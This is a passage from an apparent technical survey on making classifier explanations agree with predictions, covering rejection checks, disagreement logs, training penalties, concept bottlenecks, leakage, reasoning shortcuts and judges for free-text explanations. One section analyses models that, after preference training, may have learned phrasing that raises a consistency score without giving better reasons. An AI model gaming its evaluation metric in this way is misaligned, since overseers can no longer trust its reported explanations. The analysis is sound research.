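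A classifier can predict the right action but explain it badly, and its confidence in the action isn't designed to detect this. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a separate program to reject predictions with poor explanations. In their largest test, a model estimated the chance that a football shot would score and showed how much each factor, such as distance to the goal, had contributed. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations. The program ranked a good explanation above a bad one 64% of the time. Ranking by the model's confidence did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The program isn't meant to catch wrong predictions, so Stradiotti and colleagues suggest combining it with a confidence check.

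Two checks with equal accuracy at equal coverage may also reject different inputs. Suppose each rejects 900 images, 470 of which are errors. If the errors are the same, the second check catches no additional errors. If only 300 are shared, the two checks together catch 640. For a classifier that already rejects low-confidence outputs, it is worth measuring this overlap before adding an agreement check.

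*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for this approach, and it compares the explanation with both the image and the answer. A model answers a question about an image and shows the part it zoomed in on, called the crop. A smaller model then estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crop contains the relevant object, and whether the answer fits the crop. A weighted sum of these estimates determines whether the system answers.

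They compared this with a selector of the same size trained only to predict correctness. With OpenAI's o3 as the answering model and a 5% limit on errors, their selector let the system answer 23.1% of the questions in V* Bench, a test with high-resolution photographs, while the correctness-only selector let it answer none. The gap was smaller when averaged over error limits from 1% to 30%, with 70.8% answered against 61.0%. On another test, the averages were 17.5% and 16.6%. With Gemini 3 Pro on that test, a correctness-only selector did better when the model didn't zoom in.

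These results suggest that evidence helps most when a system can tolerate very few errors. They don't show that agreement alone would help as much. The SIEVES selector can detect that a crop shows the wrong object, but a rule that compares "stop" with "red light" can't, because it doesn't use the image.

### Recording the disagreement before repairing it

A repair that enforces a rule on every output removes the disagreements that rejection uses to detect likely errors. On CIFAR-10, before any repair, 9% of predictions disagree with their concepts, and 52% of those are wrong, compared with 7% of the other predictions. If a program then edits the concepts to fit the predicted class, every output passes the check, but 11% of the predictions are still wrong and nothing in the output separates the risky group from the rest.

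Disagreement is still a useful warning even if the repair can change the action. Suppose joint decoding corrected half of the about 470 errors in the risky group but introduced errors in a tenth of its 430 correct predictions. About 31% of the group would still be wrong, more than four times the error rate for outputs whose explanation and action agreed from the start.

A system should therefore check for disagreement first and save the result:

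1. Save the original action and reasons with their probabilities.
2. Apply the rule and record which condition failed, and for which reason.
3. Use this record, together with the confidence in the action, to decide whether to reject the output or repair it.
4. If the system repairs the output, attach a flag that the user or the next program can see.

The error-correcting rules that Shakarian and colleagues describe already follow this order, flagging doubtful labels before assigning new ones.

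The saved probabilities also allow a finer warning than yes or no. If the classifier gave "green light" a probability of 0.51, it only slightly favored that explanation, and deleting it to fit "stop" adds a log-odds penalty of 0.04 under minimal revision. If the probability was 0.95, the classifier's output contained strong evidence against the predicted action, and the penalty is 2.94. Engineers could rank outputs by the total penalty of their repairs and send the highest to a person. The cut-off can depend on how many cases people have time to review, as Stradiotti and colleagues suggest for their own threshold.

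A log of disagreements is also useful after the decision. If the disagreement rate jumps from 3% to 12% after a fleet of cars gets new cameras, something has probably gone wrong with the images. If the system repaired disagreements automatically and kept no log, the agreement rate would stay at 100%. The log can also reveal faulty rules. If reviewers find that most rejected outputs with "stop" and "green light" come from scenes with a pedestrian in the road, the designers should change the rule, because those outputs were right.

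## Building agreement into the model: training penalties and explanation-first designs

Repairing or rejecting outputs leaves the network unchanged. A designer who can retrain it can also add a penalty to the training loss for disagreement between the explanation and the action, which makes disagreement rarer. Alternatively, the designer can compute the action from the reasons, so that a fixed rule can prevent disagreement altogether.

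### Training on explanations without a penalty

Training a network to predict explanations as well as actions can improve its action predictions, even if the loss doesn't penalize explanations that disagree with the actions. Xu and colleagues trained their network with several values of λ, the weight of the explanation errors in the loss. At λ = 0, the network trains on actions alone. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

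| λ | All actions | Forward | Stop | Left | Right | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.562 | 0.627 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.422 |

The network trained only on actions did worst, and the largest gain was for left turns. Xu and colleagues explain that adding the reason "red light" to an image labelled "stop" shows which of its many objects mattered. The extra labels also reduce overfitting, which is a bigger problem for rare actions such as turns.

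The table has one score per setting and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The score for "forward" rises, falls and rises again, so differences of 0.03 or 0.04 may be due to chance. The gain of 0.21 for left turns is much larger. The best weight could also be above 1, since Xu and colleagues tried no larger value except training on explanations alone.

The benefit doesn't appear in every task. In *Image Classification with Consistent Supporting Evidence*, a network trained only to grade edema was right 52.4% of the time. Adding the seven findings didn't change that accuracy, but it raised the AUC, which measures how well the network's scores rank cases, from 0.836 to 0.852.

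Better action predictions also don't imply that the action and explanation heads use the same evidence. When Xu and colleagues added features of selected objects to a network that had used only features of the whole scene, the action score rose from 0.704 to 0.734, but the explanation score rose only from 0.419 to 0.422.

### Penalties for contradictions and missing support

Wang and colleagues add two terms to the usual loss, one for each condition of their agreement rule:

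L + ω1·R1 + ω2·R2.

R1 penalises incompatible reasons, R2 penalises a lack of support, and ω1 and ω2 set their strength. If ŷ is the predicted grade and p_k is the probability of finding k, the penalties for one image are

R1 = −Σ ln(1 − p_k), summed over the findings in I1(ŷ),

R2 = −ln(max p_k), with the maximum over the findings in I2(ŷ).

Suppose the network gives "mild" a probability of 0.6 and "moderate" 0.4, and gives septal lines, which contradict "mild", a probability of 0.7. Septal lines add −ln 0.3 = 1.20 to R1. If the most probable finding that supports "mild" has a probability of only 0.2, R2 is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth version, so training raises the probabilities of all the supporting findings, but mostly those already probable.

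These hard forms of the penalties treat the predicted grade as fixed, so they directly change only the findings. In effect, they turn the deletion and addition repairs into extra training labels. Neither penalty needs a human label, which is useful because only 7,802 of the roughly 238,000 X-rays had a grade. But when the predicted grade is wrong, as it was on almost half of the test images, the extra labels can be wrong too.

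The soft forms compute the penalty for every possible grade and weight it by that grade's probability. In the example, septal lines contradict "mild" but not "moderate", so they add 0.6 × 1.20 = 0.72. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the probability of septal lines or by moving probability from "mild" to "moderate", so the evidence can correct the grade. But no finding contradicts "severe", so a network could bring the soft R1 to zero by grading every image as severe, which the ordinary classification loss has to prevent.

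Wang and colleagues tested the hard forms on 498 X-rays, after an expert radiologist corrected errors in the grades. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the last column is the mean of the seven accuracies they report for individual findings.

| ω1, ω2 | Incompatible findings per image | Images without support | Grading accuracy | Accuracy on findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.507 | 4.8% | 0.524 | 0.780 |
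| 3, 3 | 0.277 | 2.3% | 0.523 | 0.792 |
| 10, 6 | 0.218 | 3.0% | 0.512 | 0.772 |
| 30, 10 | 0.112 | 1.9% | 0.499 | 0.754 |

The mildest setting removed 45% of the incompatible findings with no visible loss of accuracy. The strongest removed 78%, but accuracy fell on six of the seven findings, most on hilar congestion (from 0.771 to 0.679). Grading accuracy also fell by 2.5 percentage points, or about 12 images, though this could be chance, because accuracy at this setting varied by about 2 points between runs.

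Wang and colleagues accept less accurate findings because the findings are now rarely inconsistent with the grade. This argument is weak if a doctor relies on the findings themselves, since a consistent finding can still be false. The researchers reply that a doctor can look for the stated finding in the image, see that it is missing, and understand why the grade is wrong. This requires a person to check the image, because an automatic check for agreement would accept the output.

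Each penalty used alone made the other fault worse, but using both reduced both faults. The penalties conflict because all images share the same network weights. Within a single image they don't, since no finding both supports and contradicts the same grade. The easiest way to lower R1 is to mark fewer findings everywhere, which also removes findings that some grades need as support. Lowering R2 pushes the network to mark more findings, including some that contradict the predicted grade. For example, if training raises the score for hilar congestion on images that the network grades as mild, the score also tends to rise on similar images that it grades as "no edema", where hilar congestion is a contradiction.

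In a preliminary comparison, the soft forms reduced disagreement about as well as the hard forms and seemed to avoid the loss of accuracy on findings.

Penalties add no computation at inference, but they don't guarantee agreement. Even the strongest setting left about one incompatible finding for every nine images. A system that needs every output to agree must still repair or reject some, though far fewer than it would without a penalty.

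### Penalties for other rules

The same approach works for any logical rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the semantic loss, which is

−ln Σ p(c), summed over every combination of reasons c that the rule allows with the correct action.

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and go otherwise. The network predicts them independently, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. If the correct action is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.58 = 0.54. If it is "go", both must be absent, and the loss is −ln 0.42 = 0.87.

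Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic instead, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. This can be faster because the program doesn't have to add up all the combinations. But two ways of writing the same rule can produce different penalties, so how the designer writes a rule affects what the network learns.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning what the designer intended. Takemura and Inoue (2026) show this with handwritten digits in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They replace all the labels for the digit 6 with the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can obey this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down image. In driving, a network could satisfy "if there is a red light, stop" by never reporting red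 lights. Takemura and Inoue tie each network output to one logical statement, so that when a rule is broken, training directly corrects the output responsible. In their tests on digits, this reduced such behaviour compared with earlier methods.

### Computing the action from the reasons

In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts the reasons, called concepts, and a second part predicts the action from the concepts alone. Explain-then-predict models apply the same idea to text, with one model writing an explanation and another predicting the action from it.

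In a bottleneck, unlike the two-head design, the action depends on the concepts. If a radiologist corrects a finding, the model can therefore recompute the grade. But the second stage is usually a layer of learned weights, which may not match any rule. Training could give "solid line on the left" a positive weight for turning left, and the model would then output an action that contradicts its explanation.

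A logic layer replaces the learned weights with a fixed rule. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, calculates

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x),

where x is the image, c is a combination of concepts, and p(y | c) is zero for any action that breaks the rule given c. With the same probabilities of 0.4 for a red light and 0.3 for a pedestrian, the possible combinations are:

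| Concepts | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.42 | go |
| red light only | 0.28 | stop |
| pedestrian only | 0.18 | stop |
| both | 0.12 | stop |

The three combinations that require stopping have a total probability of 0.58, so DeepProbLog outputs "stop". Yet the most probable single combination is "neither", which means "go". Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning choose the most probable concepts before the action, so they would output "go" from the same probabilities. Adding up the combinations is safer in this example because there is probably some reason to stop, even though the network doesn't identify which one.

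The guarantee is limited because the layer rules out actions that contradict a whole combination of concepts, but many interfaces show each concept separately if its probability exceeds 0.5. In the example, neither concept reaches that threshold, so the reader would see "stop" with no reason. The designer should instead display the most probable combination that leads to the chosen action, which is "red light only".

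With that choice, every displayed pair obeys the rule, on both familiar and new kinds of images. The semantic loss can't guarantee this because it applies the rule only during training. Marconato and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even when the concepts are wrong. It therefore doesn't ensure that the action is correct either.

The guarantee can require a lot of computation. For BDD-OIA, the sum in principle includes roughly 2.1 million combinations of concepts. DeepProbLog avoids this by first translating the rule into a compact circuit that reuses shared parts of the calculation. For some rules, even the smallest circuit is too large.

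### The accuracy cost of incomplete reasons

A bottleneck can't distinguish two images that have the same concepts. Suppose 100 images have "road is clear" as their only concept, but in 5 of them the road is blocked by a fallen branch, which isn't on the concept list. Even with perfect concept detection, the model must choose the same action for all 100. The best it can do is drive forward every time, which is right for 95 images and hits the branch in the other 5. In general, the highest possible accuracy is the share of images whose correct action is the most common one for their combination of concepts.

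Wang and colleagues say they didn't use a bottleneck because a poor choice of findings can't limit the grade's accuracy as much when the grade doesn't depend on the findings alone.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* compares several explanation-first models on BDD-OIA. The scores are mean F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic layer, trained on action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
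| The same, with a penalty for using few concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Logic layer, trained on action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, with the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts trained separately, then a logic layer | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Bottleneck with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

When the network learned the concepts only from human labels and the rules then derived the actions, the action score was 64.8. Letting the action labels shape the concepts raised it to 71.4 but lowered the concept score by about 21 points. The two-head network of Xu and colleagues had a mean action score of 71.8 on this scale. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a logic layer lowers the action score only slightly if the concepts are free to change their meaning, and by about 3.6 points if training also uses the concept labels. The concept scores of the two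 papers are probably not comparable, since Xu and colleagues report a mean of only 20.8.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the human labels. For many images labelled "turn left", annotators marked the concepts that would permit the turn as absent. A model that reproduced those concept labels perfectly would get the action wrong.

Bortolotti and colleagues found a larger drop in action scores on SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same actions, concepts and rules as BDD-OIA. A concept bottleneck model scored 0.60 on actions and 0.61 on concepts, while an ordinary network without a bottleneck scored 0.93 on actions and 0.44 on concepts. They measured the ordinary network's concepts by searching its internal features, a noisy method. The bottleneck model had labels for only nine concepts, on about 700 images.

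Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the bottleneck's low action score to its final layer, a weighted sum that they consider too simple for the task. But a weighted sum can represent rules like those for turning. If the three permitting concepts each have a weight of 1 and the three forbidding concepts each have a weight of −4, the total exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one concept permits the turn and none forbids it. Wrongly predicted concepts therefore probably explain part of the low score.

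### Leakage

Concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest, an effect researchers call leakage. A score is a number between 0 and 1, and the second stage can use its exact value while the reader sees only "present" or "absent".

In the fallen branch example, the network could learn during training to output "road is clear" with a score of 0.95 on empty roads and 0.60 when a branch is in the way. If the second stage learns to stop whenever the score is below 0.8, the car correctly stops for the branch. But both scores are above 0.5, so the displayed explanation is "road is clear" in both cases. Leakage removes the bottleneck's accuracy limit, but the displayed explanation no longer accounts for the action.

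Engineers can test for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage and measuring how far action accuracy falls. A drop doesn't prove leakage, because rounding also discards uncertainty about the concepts. A score of 0.45 for "pedestrian" calls for more caution than a score of 0.05, but both round to 0. A more specific test takes images with identical rounded concepts and checks whether the exact scores still predict the correct action. If they do, engineers can examine whether the differences in scores reflect uncertainty about the named concepts or something unlisted, such as branches.

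When the concepts are trained separately from the actions, action errors no longer affect the concept scores, so training no longer rewards leakage. This design had the lowest action score on BDD-OIA. The bottleneck with unnamed concepts instead uses them to pass extra information explicitly to the second stage. It scored well on both actions and concepts, but a reader who sees only the named concepts can't tell how much the unnamed ones contributed.

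Permanently rounding the scores doesn't solve the whole problem. Twenty-one yes/no concepts can carry 21 bits of information, but four yes/no actions need only 4. The network can use the spare capacity to make a concept encode something other than what its name describes.

### Reasoning shortcuts

In a reasoning shortcut, a model obeys the rules and predicts the right actions, but its concepts don't mean what their names say. Suppose the rule is "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light", and engineers train the model on action labels alone. The model could then mark "red light" for every pedestrian:

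| In the scene | Model's concepts | Action | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | yes |
| red light | red light | stop | yes |
| pedestrian | red light | stop | yes |
| both | red light | stop | yes |

Every action is correct, and every explanation includes a reason that supports the action and none that contradicts it. The training loss is as low as it would be with the right concepts, so minimizing it does not favor them. More images won't help, because the table already covers every possible scene.

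*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives a way to count such solutions. The count includes every mapping from real scenes to reported concepts that still produces the right action. Here, a scene with neither cause must map to "neither", the only combination that means "go". Each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three combinations that mean "stop". This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, only one of which is correct. If the model also has a "green light" concept that doesn't affect the rule, there are 2^2 × 6^6 = 186,624 solutions.

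The count assumes a network flexible enough to produce any of these mappings. If the designer could force the "pedestrian" output to depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" output only on red lights, only the correct mapping would remain. In two simple tests, one with logical bits and one with pairs of handwritten digits, a restriction of this kind reduced the share of models with a shortcut to zero, from between 83% and 100%. This restriction is much harder to apply to a street scene, where both concepts come from the same image.

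Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if users only need accurate actions that obey the rules. Shortcuts become a problem when someone relies on the concepts. If engineers reused the model in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when someone is in the road, because the model reports pedestrians as red lights. Bortolotti and colleagues tested a similar rule change on SDD-OIA, and the logic-layer model's action score fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

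Shortcuts can also mislead safety inspectors. An inspector might use formal methods to prove that the car stops whenever the model detects a pedestrian. If the model never detects one, that statement is true even if the car hits people in the road.

### Concept quality on driving images

The concept score of 39.4 for the logic layer trained on action labels shows how far concepts can drift. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* reports similar scores for the same kind of model on BDD-OIA, with 72% for actions and 34% for concepts. For some actions, the model predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene, whatever the real causes were.

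The model also assigned high confidence to its wrong concepts. Its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.84 for all concepts together.

Confidence in the action doesn't reveal the problem. In a test on handwritten digits, the same kind of model had a calibration error of only 0.02 on its final answers but 0.69 on its concepts. A system that rejects outputs with low action confidence would therefore accept most explanations that came from a shortcut.

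Models without logic layers can have poor concepts too. On SDD-OIA, all five designs that Bortolotti and colleagues tested scored 0.61 or less on concepts. But the logic-layer model used especially few of the possible combinations, about one in seven on average.

### Concept labels

The most direct remedy is to train on human labels for the concepts as well as the actions. On BDD-OIA, this greatly improved the concept predictions but lowered the action score by about three points. If annotators label every concept in every possible scene, only the correct solution fits the training data.

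A few concept labels may not be enough on their own. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tests models that add two handwritten digits but see only 16 of the 100 possible pairs during training. Labels for some of the digits left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1 out of 100. Combining those labels with the penalty for using few concepts raised it to 88.0. The penalty alone helped on BDD-OIA, but it doesn't determine which concept should have which name.

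Choosing the right examples to label can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) calculate that choosing between n remaining solutions with r concept names requires at least log n / log r labels, rounded up.

In their example, a network has four outputs for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules require two pairs of outputs each to add up to 3. Eight assignments of digits to outputs satisfy the rules, so at least two labels are necessary. Two are enough because if one output is labelled 0, its partner must be 3, and a second label settles the other pair. In less favourable cases, a person may have to label every output that is in doubt.

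### Awareness of uncertainty

Engineers without concept labels can at least make the model uncertain about the affected concepts. BEARS trains several concept networks one after another, using a loss that favors correct actions and concept predictions that differ from those of the earlier networks. The final model averages the networks' predictions. If one network reports pedestrians as red lights and another reports red lights as pedestrians, the average splits its probability between the two concepts, so the reader can see that neither is reliable.

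A single network often can't express this uncertainty. Takemura and colleagues cite 2025 work by van Krieken and colleagues showing that the usual assumption of independent concepts is an obstacle. Suppose the input shows that the car must stop, but not whether the reason is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network gives each concept an independent probability of 0.5, there is a 25% chance that neither is present, so the probability of "stop" is 0.75. To raise this to 1, the network must give one of the concepts a probability of 1. Training on the actions therefore pushes it towards unjustified confidence in one concept. An average of two networks avoids this, because each can give "stop" a probability of 1 based on a different concept.

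On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the calibration error over all concepts from 0.84 to 0.58. For the concepts related to going forward and stopping, it fell from 0.75 to 0.14. Simply averaging separately trained networks only reduced these errors to 0.79 and 0.62, so the reward for disagreement was important. Training time grows with the number of networks, and the experiments used between five and ten.

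This remedy gives a system a reason to withhold an unreliable explanation while still acting on the prediction, but it doesn't correct the concepts. It can also show people which labels would be most useful. In a test with coloured shapes, requesting labels where BEARS was least certain raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests. Requests based on ordinary confidence did no better than random ones, and both levelled off at about 75%.

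### Richer rules

More rules can also rule out shortcuts. Suppose the model is trained for both an ordinary car and an ambulance in an emergency, which must stop only for pedestrians. A scene with only a red light now requires the car to stop and the ambulance to go, so the model has to mark "red light" and not "pedestrian". A scene with a pedestrian requires both vehicles to stop, so the model has to mark "pedestrian", but it may or may not also mark "red light". This leaves 4 solutions instead of 27, and none of them marks a pedestrian as only a red light.

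In one test, models that learned only to add certain pairs of digits had a concept score of about 0. When they learned to add and multiply the same pairs, all three designs scored above 98. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and has its own labels.

Before training, designers can check whether the rules allow only the intended assignment of names to outputs. Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to search for other assignments that satisfy every rule. If the solver finds one, the program adds a fact that excludes it, such as the correct name of one output, and searches again. Checking whether the assignment is unique is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set of rules.

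A quicker test is to swap two names and see whether the rules still hold. "Pedestrian" and "red light" fail because "pedestrian or red light" means the same in either order. But passing this test isn't enough. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, each of three outputs must be one higher than the last, with 2 wrapping around to 0. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one does not.

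Their main results also assume that each output has its own name. Calling both pedestrians and red lights "red light" violates that assumption, so designers of driving systems should use the version of the search that allows two outputs to share a name.

For BDD-OIA, rules about the four actions can't fix the meaning of every concept, because a car, a person, a rider or any other obstacle all mean "stop". The names of these four obstacle concepts can therefore be assigned in 24 ways without breaking a rule or changing an action. To tell the concepts apart, designers would need concept labels or a task in which the kind of obstacle matters, such as deciding how much room to leave when passing.

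## Checking free-text explanations against the prediction

A rule for fixed explanation labels needs only a table of which reasons support which actions. Nobody can write such a table for free-text explanations, because a model can word the same reason in countless ways and give reasons no designer anticipated. Searching for keywords doesn't work either, because "the light is red", "the light is no longer red" and "the next lane has a red light" all contain "red" but support different actions.

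Checking a written explanation requires a judge to decide whether it agrees with the prediction. The judge can be a person, a large language model, or a smaller network trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

### Three tests of increasing strictness

The most lenient test accepts an explanation unless it contradicts the prediction. A stricter test requires entailment, so that someone who read only the explanation could work out the prediction. The strictest requires the explanation to support this prediction better than the alternatives. Suppose a classifier predicts that a hotel review is truthful and not deceptive:

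| Explanation | No contradiction | Entailment | Favors "truthful" over "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The reviewer never stayed at the hotel." | fail | fail | fail |
| "The review is about a hotel in Chicago." | pass | fail | fail |
| "The review is truthful because it uses positive language." | pass | pass | fail |
| "Hotel records confirm the stay and every detail." | pass | pass | pass |

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) shows an example in which GPT-4 gave positive language as a reason for calling a review truthful and also for calling it deceptive. This reason fits either answer, so the explanation entails the prediction only because it repeats the prediction.

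The order of strictness has exceptions. The explanation "The reviewer complains about the noisy lift beside room 412" makes a real stay more likely but doesn't prove it, so it favors the label "truthful" without entailing it. A designer who compares the alternatives therefore has to set a numerical threshold for how much support is enough.

### The weight-of-evidence score

Zhao and Daumé base their score on an older statistical measure called the weight of evidence. Let q be the question together with the review, a the model's answer, ¬a the opposite answer, e the explanation, and M the probability that the model gives to a text. The score compares how likely the model is to write e for each answer:

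C(e) = ln [M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a)].

By Bayes' rule, M(e | q, a) = M(a | q, e) · M(e | q) / M(a | q), and the same holds for ¬a. Dividing one by the other cancels M(e | q) and leaves

C(e) = ln [M(a | q, e) / M(¬a | q, e)] − ln [M(a | q) / M(¬a | q)].

The score is the log-odds of the answer with the explanation minus the log-odds without it. Zhao and Daumé use this form because the probability of a whole text is harder to estimate and depends on its length. They ask the model the same question twice, once with the review alone and once with the explanation added as an "analysis".

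Suppose the model first gives "truthful" a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1.

| Probability after reading the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 3.48 − 1.39 = 2.09 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 − 1.39 = 1.56 |
| 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98 |

Zhao and Daumé count an explanation as consistent if it scores above 2, meaning it multiplies the odds by at least 7.4. In the last row, the model would still answer "truthful", but the explanation has made that answer less likely.

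With more than two possible answers, the score depends on which alternatives the predicted answer is compared with. Suppose a model grades a scan as mild (0.3), moderate (0.5) or severe (0.2), and the explanation changes these probabilities to 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The odds of "moderate" against both alternatives combined rise from 1 to 1.5, for a score of 0.41. Against "severe" alone, they fall from 2.5 to 1.7, for a score of −0.38. A strict check would require a positive score against each alternative.

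Zhao and Daumé trained three small open models to detect fake reviews by labeling hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and product reviews from Amazon as "truthful" or "deceptive". The models reached F1 scores of 93% to 94%, but their explanations did much worse. Scores were below zero for 62% of the explanations from Yi-1.5, 75% from Llama-2 and 86% from Mistral, and even larger shares scored below 2. All three models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

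The scores may also overstate how bad the explanations were. The review stays in the prompt when the model answers again, so an explanation that points to a detail the model has already used adds no new evidence and should score about 0, however accurate it is. The models had also learned to answer from the review alone, so any added text might make them less confident. A drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 gives the explanation a score of −0.70. Replacing the explanation with neutral text would show how much of the drop comes from the change of format.

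Changing the wording of the prompt also changed which explanations scored best. Zhao and Daumé compared three wordings and found rank correlations (Kendall's tau) from about 0.27 to 0.56, which they describe as relatively robust. But at 0.27, two wordings agree on which of two explanations is better less than two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

### Training models to write consistent explanations

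Zhao and Daumé then trained the models to write higher-scoring explanations, using direct preference optimization (DPO). For each training review, they sampled 80 explanations and paired some of the highest-scoring with some of the lowest-scoring. DPO makes the better explanation in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the model before training. The table shows the average scores before and after DPO.

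| Model | Hotel reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6 → −0.5 | −6.5 → −3.7 |
| Llama-2 | −3.9 → 2.7 | −4.4 → −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.3 → 5.1 | −1.7 → 0.1 |

All six averages rose, but only two ended above 2. The paper reports gains of 43% to 292%, but percentages mean little for a score that can be zero or negative. Yi-1.5's rise of 3.8 points on hotel reviews counts as 292%, while Llama-2's rise of 6.6 points is only 169%.

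The scoring method was the same in training and testing, so the models may have learned phrases that raise the score without giving better reasons. One explanation scored −2.7 before training and 2.0 afterwards. The new version opens by stating that the review is truthful, which alone could make that answer more likely. Deleting such statements before scoring would show how much they contribute to the score.

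### Errors by the judge

Most systems use a simpler check, in which a language model decides whether the explanation entails the prediction. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) did this for models that explain whether a social media post is hateful. GPT-4o-mini read each explanation with the predicted label and chose "entail", "contradict" or "neutral", or "undefined" if the label or explanation was missing. Across three test sets and several versions of the models, 96.4% to 99.6% of explanations entailed the label and 0.4% to 3.6% contradicted it.

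One of the researchers also labelled 150 random outputs. These labels agreed with GPT-4o-mini's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But this hardly tests whether GPT-4o-mini can recognize a contradiction, because at those rates 150 outputs contain only about one to five. A better test would have people label a few hundred outputs, half of them chosen because GPT-4o-mini flagged them.

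Even a good judge's warnings are often wrong when contradictions are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 explanations contradict the prediction, and the judge catches 90% of them but flags 1% of the others. It flags 180 real contradictions and 98 consistent explanations, so 35% of its warnings are wrong. If it flags 5% of the consistent explanations instead, 73% of its warnings are wrong.

Another reason the entailment rates are high is that the test is easy. In a sample output from Nghiem and colleagues, the explanation ends by calling the post an example of implicit hate, which is the predicted label. An explanation that names its label will nearly always entail it, whether or not the label is right. The models' average F1 scores across the classes were about 0.6 to 0.7, so many wrong labels must have come with explanations that entailed them.

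In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) hid the prediction from the judge of each explanation so that it could not influence the judge's decision. Their models look at an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and predict whether the image conveys the message persuasively. The judge saw only the explanation and decided whether it supported the answer "persuasive". A program could then compare this decision with the model's prediction. As judge, GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly with human annotators (kappa 0.99), and a small NLI network did nearly as well (0.95).

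Checking the explanation against the image was much harder, and GPT-5's kappa was only 0.15. Lee and colleagues raised it to 0.42 with clearer instructions, worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. That judge took about two seconds per explanation, which is fast enough for moderating posts but too slow for a moving car.

### Selecting an explanation at inference

A system that can't retrain its model can use the judge to choose among several explanations:

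1. Predict the answer.
2. Sample k explanations for that answer.
3. Discard the explanations that fail the test.
4. Output the best remaining one, or withhold the explanation if none remains.

If each explanation passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k explanations passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. About 14% of Mistral's explanations had a non-negative weight-of-evidence score. At that rate, five samples would give a 54% chance of finding at least one, and 80 samples would make it almost certain.

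Zhao and Daumé sampled explanations from Mistral for preference training, and the best one for each review averaged only −2.1 for hotels and −2.8 for products. The samples were not independent: when one of Mistral's explanations failed, the others for the same review usually failed too. Selecting the best sample looks much more useful for Llama-2, whose best explanations for hotel reviews averaged 4.4. That is higher than the 2.7 it averaged after preference training, although the two figures come from different reviews.

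Sampling several explanations and keeping one that passes can also hide errors, because the model writes every explanation to fit an answer it has already chosen. Suppose a single explanation passes 70% of the time when the answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so a failed check is a useful warning. With ten independent samples, at least one explanation passes for nearly every right answer, but also for 89% of wrong ones. A system should therefore record how many samples passed, not only whether one did.

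If no explanation passes, the system can still give the answer without one. Withholding the answer too would have been a poor choice for the fake-review models. They were wrong on only about 6% or 7% of reviews, so about nine in ten of the answers withheld for a negative score would have been correct.

### Correct answers with contradictory explanations

Lee and colleagues trained one version of their models with a reward that depended only on the final answer. In one test of this version, 21 explanations contradicted the answer, and 17 of those answers were correct. For example, the message for one picture was "Do not place flammable items near the gas stove". The explanation described the image as persuasive, but the model answered that it was not, which agreed with the human annotators.

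Since there are only two possible answers, changing the 21 answers to match their explanations would have turned 17 correct answers into errors and corrected 4. The test sets held about 206 images on average, so accuracy would have fallen by about 6 percentage points. Rejecting the 21 outputs would probably not have helped either, because 81% of them were correct, while the average balanced accuracy of this version (the mean of its accuracy on persuasive and unpersuasive images) was between 53% and 72%, depending on the model.

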